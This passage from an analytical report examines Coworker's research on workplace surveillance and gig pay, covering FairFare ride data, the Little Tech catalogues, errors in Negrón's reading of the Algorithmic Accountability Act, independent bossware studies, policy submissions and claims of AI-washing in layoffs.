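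The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 rides. Uber kept 30% on average, but the researchers had excluded rides on which it lost money, which raised the average. Drivers had guessed 55%, so the average was of limited use to the campaign. Organizers found extreme cases more helpful, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more.

A small group of volunteers can also give a misleading picture of a trend. Among the Colorado drivers, Uber's share fell from about 44% in 2021–2022 to about 24% in 2024. But a Columbia Business School study found that it rose to 42% by the end of 2024, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), a report from the workers' rights group NELP.

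FairFare may have achieved more than the Shipt Calculator. In June 2024 Colorado passed a law that requires companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received for each trip. The union's organizers said FairFare's data had helped them negotiate the bill, but the researchers interviewed only two of them and couldn't trace any particular wording in the bill to the data. The 2025 version of the paper reports that organizers believed FairFare helped influence the bill's "language and passage". *FairFare*, the journal version (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026), reports only that the tool "helped influence state-level advocacy".

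According to *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025), FairFare had data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts by December 2025. Individual drivers can also use it to print a record of their earnings. In Seattle, drivers wrongly removed from a company's app can claim compensation, but they have to document 12 weeks of earnings.

A project in Delhi shows how easily this kind of study can fail. In *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) describe working with a union to build GigSaathi, a WhatsApp tool for riders at the grocery delivery company Blinkit. They asked riders to send a screenshot of their earnings every week. Most stopped responding, even after daily reminders and eight in-person visits, and many had left the job or changed shifts. The researchers ended up with 41 orders and 23 weekly records, too few to say much about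 Blinkit's pay.

The riders had little to gain at first because the tool needed a lot of data before it could produce useful results. A Shipt shopper could get an answer after ten orders, which might fit in a few screenshots. The Shipt Calculator also didn't depend on people coming back, and 47% of its contributors sent all their data in a single day.

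## The Little Tech reports and the debate over AI at work

The Shipt study examined one company's software, but Coworker has also tried to map the wider market. *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers* (Negrón, 2021) catalogued more than 550 products, from keystroke loggers to software that scores job interviews. Wilneida Negrón, Coworker's director of research and policy, gave the name Little Tech to the smaller vendors, startups and data brokers whose products collect data on workers. She argued that politicians were so focused on Google, Amazon and Facebook that they were overlooking hundreds of lesser-known companies.

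### The 2021 catalogue

The project grew out of conversations with workers during the pandemic, who were suddenly dealing with thermal cameras at work, apps that advanced their wages and facial recognition checks for unemployment benefits. From November 2020 to May 2021, Coworker listed such products in a public database. Where it could, it recorded which workers and industries each product targeted, what the privacy policy allowed, who had invested and what patents were pending. It relied on public material, such as terms of service, the permissions listed in Google's app store, and Crunchbase, a directory of startups and their investors, and did not test the products.

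The timing affected the results, since about 40% of the products promoted workplace safety, which in 2020 often meant fever checks and symptom surveys. Some of these products have probably disappeared since. Another 38% dealt with hiring, gig work and other parts of the job market. Negrón left out non-US products and gig companies such as Uber and DoorDash, and stopped collecting once she thought she had enough evidence. She counted products rather than companies, so despite the name "Little Tech," the report also covers software from Microsoft, Oracle and IBM.

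One of Negrón's most striking examples is Perceptyx, which polls a client's staff about job satisfaction, compares the answers with 12 million responses from other companies, and estimates how likely the staff are to unionize. She says 30% of the Fortune 100 used it. InterGuard advertised that employers could install its software secretly to investigate a worker. Its example of suspicious behavior was looking at a job listings site before starting work.

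The evidence on pay is thinner. Negrón relies mainly on Coworker's own Shipt study and does not mention that its participants were volunteers. She also describes products that could hold pay down in less obvious ways, such as Horsefly, which helps employers find qualified people in neighboring industries who might accept lower salaries.

Negrón warns that some online hiring tests are unsuitable for people with ADHD, dyslexia or color blindness, and that some screening software penalizes gaps in a résumé even when pregnancy or illness caused them. She concludes that many of these products discriminate, but she has no data on who got hired. One of her examples shows that outside pressure can work, since HireVue stopped analyzing applicants' faces after an independent audit and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

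Negrón blames investors for letting such products spread. Venture capital firms were racing to fund startups, and she cites an Amnesty International finding that only one of the 50 largest of these firms had any process for checking a company's effect on human rights. Only 35% of the products in the database came with any information about privacy and data sharing. Many vendors said they would treat workers' data as an asset if they sold the business.

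### Did the law miss Argyle?

Negrón's main example of a company too small for the law to reach is Argyle, the data broker that supplies FairFare with drivers' trip records. Argyle, founded in 2018, also passes employment records to lenders and insurers that want to check a worker's income. It told investors that it had the records of 80% of US gig workers and that most of its clients were payday lenders.

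The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have directed the FTC to require companies to assess their automated decision systems for problems such as bias. According to Negrón, the bill would have applied only to companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue or data on more than 100 million people. By Negrón's figures, Argyle would have been exempt, since its estimated revenue was under $30 million and it claimed to have records on about 40 million people.

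But Negrón got the bill wrong. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* sets the second threshold at one million people, not 100 million. It also covers data brokers of any size, including businesses that give third parties access to information about people who are not their customers or employees. Argyle would almost certainly have been covered on both grounds.

A weaker version of her general point holds, because a startup that scored job applicants for a handful of employers could have fallen below both thresholds without being a data broker. New (2019), in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, also criticized the bill for targeting large firms when small ones could do as much harm. New was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with little sympathy for heavy regulation. In any case, the bill died in committee, so it regulated neither Argyle nor Google.

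Other parts of Negrón's account of Argyle also need care. In one place she lists Target and Home Depot among the employers whose workers' records Argyle could access, and in another she says Argyle was still "targeting" them. She writes that Argyle "was found to be breaking" anti-hacking laws, but her source is a Vice story about websites that paid workers for their logins, not a ruling by a court or regulator. She also says Argyle locks workers out of their own data. Colorado drivers later used it, through FairFare, to get their records out of Uber, so the service can help a union as well as a lender, depending on who pays for it.

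### The 2025 sequel

In *Little Tech Goes Global*, Negrón (2025) extended the research to Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. She and her contributors found startups, many with Silicon Valley funding, selling surveillance tools in countries where privacy law was weak or poorly enforced. Some vendors in Mexico and Colombia visited workers' homes and collected data on their families. In India, sanitation workers wore "wellness" devices and were fined for resting.

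Coworker audited more than 150 startups and regional companies, according to Rest of World's *My boss is the app*. The article sorts the products into five kinds: attendance systems, identity checks, productivity dashboards, software that makes or predicts personnel decisions, and apps that manage gig workers.

The Colombian delivery app Rappi is an example of the last kind. It tracks couriers' locations and assigns them orders. Couriers who turn on its "auto accept" setting can no longer decline orders, but those who leave it off don't qualify for bonuses. They therefore have a reason to take bad orders without a manager telling them to. Carolina Ramírez, a courier, told Rest of World that she works 14-hour days to earn a weekly bonus of 100,000 pesos, about $25.

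Office software can be less visible to the worker. Ahgora, a Brazilian company, sells a system that shows managers in real time who is at work. It also tracks productivity and uses past records to predict problems such as absences. A manager can act on a predicted absence before it happens, and the worker may never learn about the prediction.

Ayden Férdeline, who worked on both reports, told Rest of World that companies use Latin America as a testing ground and then take successful products elsewhere, often, but not always, with more safeguards. This is a different problem from the one Negrón described in 2021. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria already have privacy laws, so lowering a size threshold would achieve little there without better enforcement.

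It is harder to judge how representative the findings are. An "audit" could mean anything from reading a privacy notice to testing an app, and Coworker's summary doesn't specify. The workers' accounts in Rest of World show what some of the products are like to use, but they come from only a few people.

### The other "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, uses "Little Tech" approvingly for startups in general. Rest of World credits the firm with popularizing the term, although Coworker was using it three years before the firm's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024. In 2021, Coworker also named Andreessen Horowitz as one of the investors behind "problematic" products in its database.

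Andreessen Horowitz argues that regulation protects big companies from competition because they can afford to comply with complicated rules and startups can't. Negrón argues that exempting small companies lets bad practices take hold before anyone intervenes. She also says small companies have responded quickly to new rules, but gives no source for this.

Negrón's own report contains some evidence for the investors' side. She notes that Microsoft gave all its users the rights in Europe's privacy law partly because running separate systems for different places was expensive. A startup faces the same choice with far less money. The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies, but Negrón objects to that.

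A law can avoid much of this dispute by regulating the employer instead of the vendor, because the employer then has to comply whether it bought the software from Microsoft or from a company with five employees. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Maine also bans employers from watching workers on camera at home or in their own vehicles unless the job requires it.

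### Independent evidence on bossware

A catalogue of what companies sell doesn't show how many employers use a product, which features they turn on or whether workers come to harm. Vendors also have good reason to exaggerate. Negrón, for instance, doubts that software can read emotions from a video. If she is right, the danger is that employers will reject applicants more or less at random, not that they will know what applicants feel. She suggested that workers report how employers use these products, including for purposes the vendor never advertised.

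Her claim that small vendors are at the forefront is especially hard to establish this way, because a database that mostly leaves out the largest tech companies can't show that small ones are ahead of them. Coworker repeated the claim in *The Long Shadow of Workplace Surveillance*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, but one example there is an app that Walmart asked employees to install on their own phones. The app needed constant access to the camera and location.

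The best independent test so far is *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), by researchers at Northeastern, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Columbia. They signed up for nine monitoring products as an employer, created worker accounts, and recorded the data the websites and apps sent out. Two of the nine, Hubstaff and When I Work, also appear in Negrón's 2021 report.

All nine products sent identifying details such as names and email addresses to outside companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The researchers counted 121 cases of this, 76 involving managers' accounts and 45 involving ordinary workers' accounts. The products also sent information about online activity, such as web pages visited and the device used, to 145 outside domains. Three products could track a worker's location even when the app was in the background. Only two vendors named any of the companies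 receiving the data, and their lists were incomplete.

This supports Negrón's complaint about privacy policies much better than her own survey did. But it doesn't show what the recipients did with the data. Northeastern University's press release called them "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", which makes the sharing sound more sinister than the findings do. Some recipients provide ordinary services, such as Stripe for payments and Intercom for customer support. Deputy, one of the vendors, said it used trusted suppliers and that the vast majority of what it shared could not identify anyone, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers' information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026).

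The best source on how common the tools are is a survey of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In the US, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD warns that its definition is broad. It includes software that draws up a weekly schedule and systems that only record hours. But more intrusive tools are common too. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' committee at the OECD, points out that 55% of US firms monitored workers' conversations.

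In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, mostly by giving them more information and letting them act faster. Nearly two-thirds of those using the tools also had at least one concern. The most common, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. And 27% said they could not follow how the software reached its results, which leaves workers little chance of challenging them.

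Tech Policy Press' *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* cites a survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University in which more than two-thirds of US workers reported some digital monitoring. Those monitored more intensely were less satisfied with their jobs. That could be because monitoring makes jobs worse, or because employers monitor bad jobs more closely.

Negrón has become more measured about employers. She told Bussewitz in 2026 that many employers who use surveillance tools do so openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them. She still thinks that others secretly rank and score their staff, and that employers tend to use the most intrusive tools on low-paid workers first.

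### Coworker in the policy debate

In May 2023 the White House asked for public comments on automated surveillance and management at work. Negrón (2023) replied for Coworker in *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, which listed many vendors. One was Veriato, whose software monitored workers' chats, emails, browsing and file transfers and gave each person a risk score, updated daily. Negrón asked the White House to question vendors about their data, fund research on discrimination and encourage assessments of each product's effect on workers. She also wanted vendors and employers to be required to get outside evaluations.

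The submission was useful as a list of leads, but Negrón often admits in it how little Coworker knew. She writes that it was hard to tell who one vendor's customers were, that another's data collection needed more investigation, and that she was unsure what went into Veriato's scores. Only the vendors and their clients could answer these questions, which is a good reason to make them disclose more.

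*Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, summarized all 217 comments. Privacy was the most frequent concern. Fifty-nine commenters said surveillance harmed workers' mental health. Forty-nine said it made work more dangerous, for example by speeding up tasks, while 15 said it prevented accidents. Trade associations cited heat monitors and targeted coaching, and one union had negotiated GPS panic buttons for hotel housekeepers. The commenters chose to write in, so the comments show the range of views but not how common each problem is.

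The comments led to little lasting federal action. In October 2023 President Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for using AI at work, and the department published them in 2024. The principles were voluntary, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Coworker was one of more than 200 commenters, and many others had raised the same issues, so there is little basis for crediting the principles to its submission.

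In California, unions have led the push for binding rules. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. The Left Hook's *The Digital Dragnet Has Expanded in the Workplace and in Immigration Enforcement* names the California Labor Federation as a key sponsor of another bill, SB 947. Unions have members and lobbyists in the state capital. Coworker is more likely to contribute research that others can use in such campaigns.

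### AI-washing

In *Starbucks workers and federal workers continue fighting for their rights* (February 2026), Coworker accused large companies of AI-washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. It suggested that the real causes were tariffs, overhiring during the pandemic and the pursuit of profit, and that mentioning AI helped the companies' share prices. It said Amazon, Salesforce and Hewlett-Packard had made "suspect claims". Coworker attributed the accusation to unnamed economists and technology experts.

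The charge is stronger against some of these companies than others. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that a large round of job cuts was not really driven by AI, at least not yet, although an earlier company announcement had mentioned AI. Salesforce's Marc Benioff was more specific, claiming that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and customer support is one of the areas where AI is most likely to replace people.

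Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or fire well over a million people in a normal month. Even if the companies' attributions were all accurate, AI accounted for less than half a percent of layoffs and firings.

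The count relies on companies' own explanations, so it can't be used to measure how much AI-washing there is. It is too high if companies blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting, and too low if they avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. It also leaves out companies that use AI to avoid hiring. Goldman does see AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, so Coworker would be wrong to dismiss the effect altogether.

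Coworker's 2021 report warned that AI would replace workers. Negrón wrote that call center software such as Cogito and Chorus could use recordings of workers to train the systems that would take over their jobs. The Meta program that employees petitioned against in 2026 is close to what she described. A company could easily blame AI for layoffs before the technology can do the work, and also record the remaining staff so that it eventually can.
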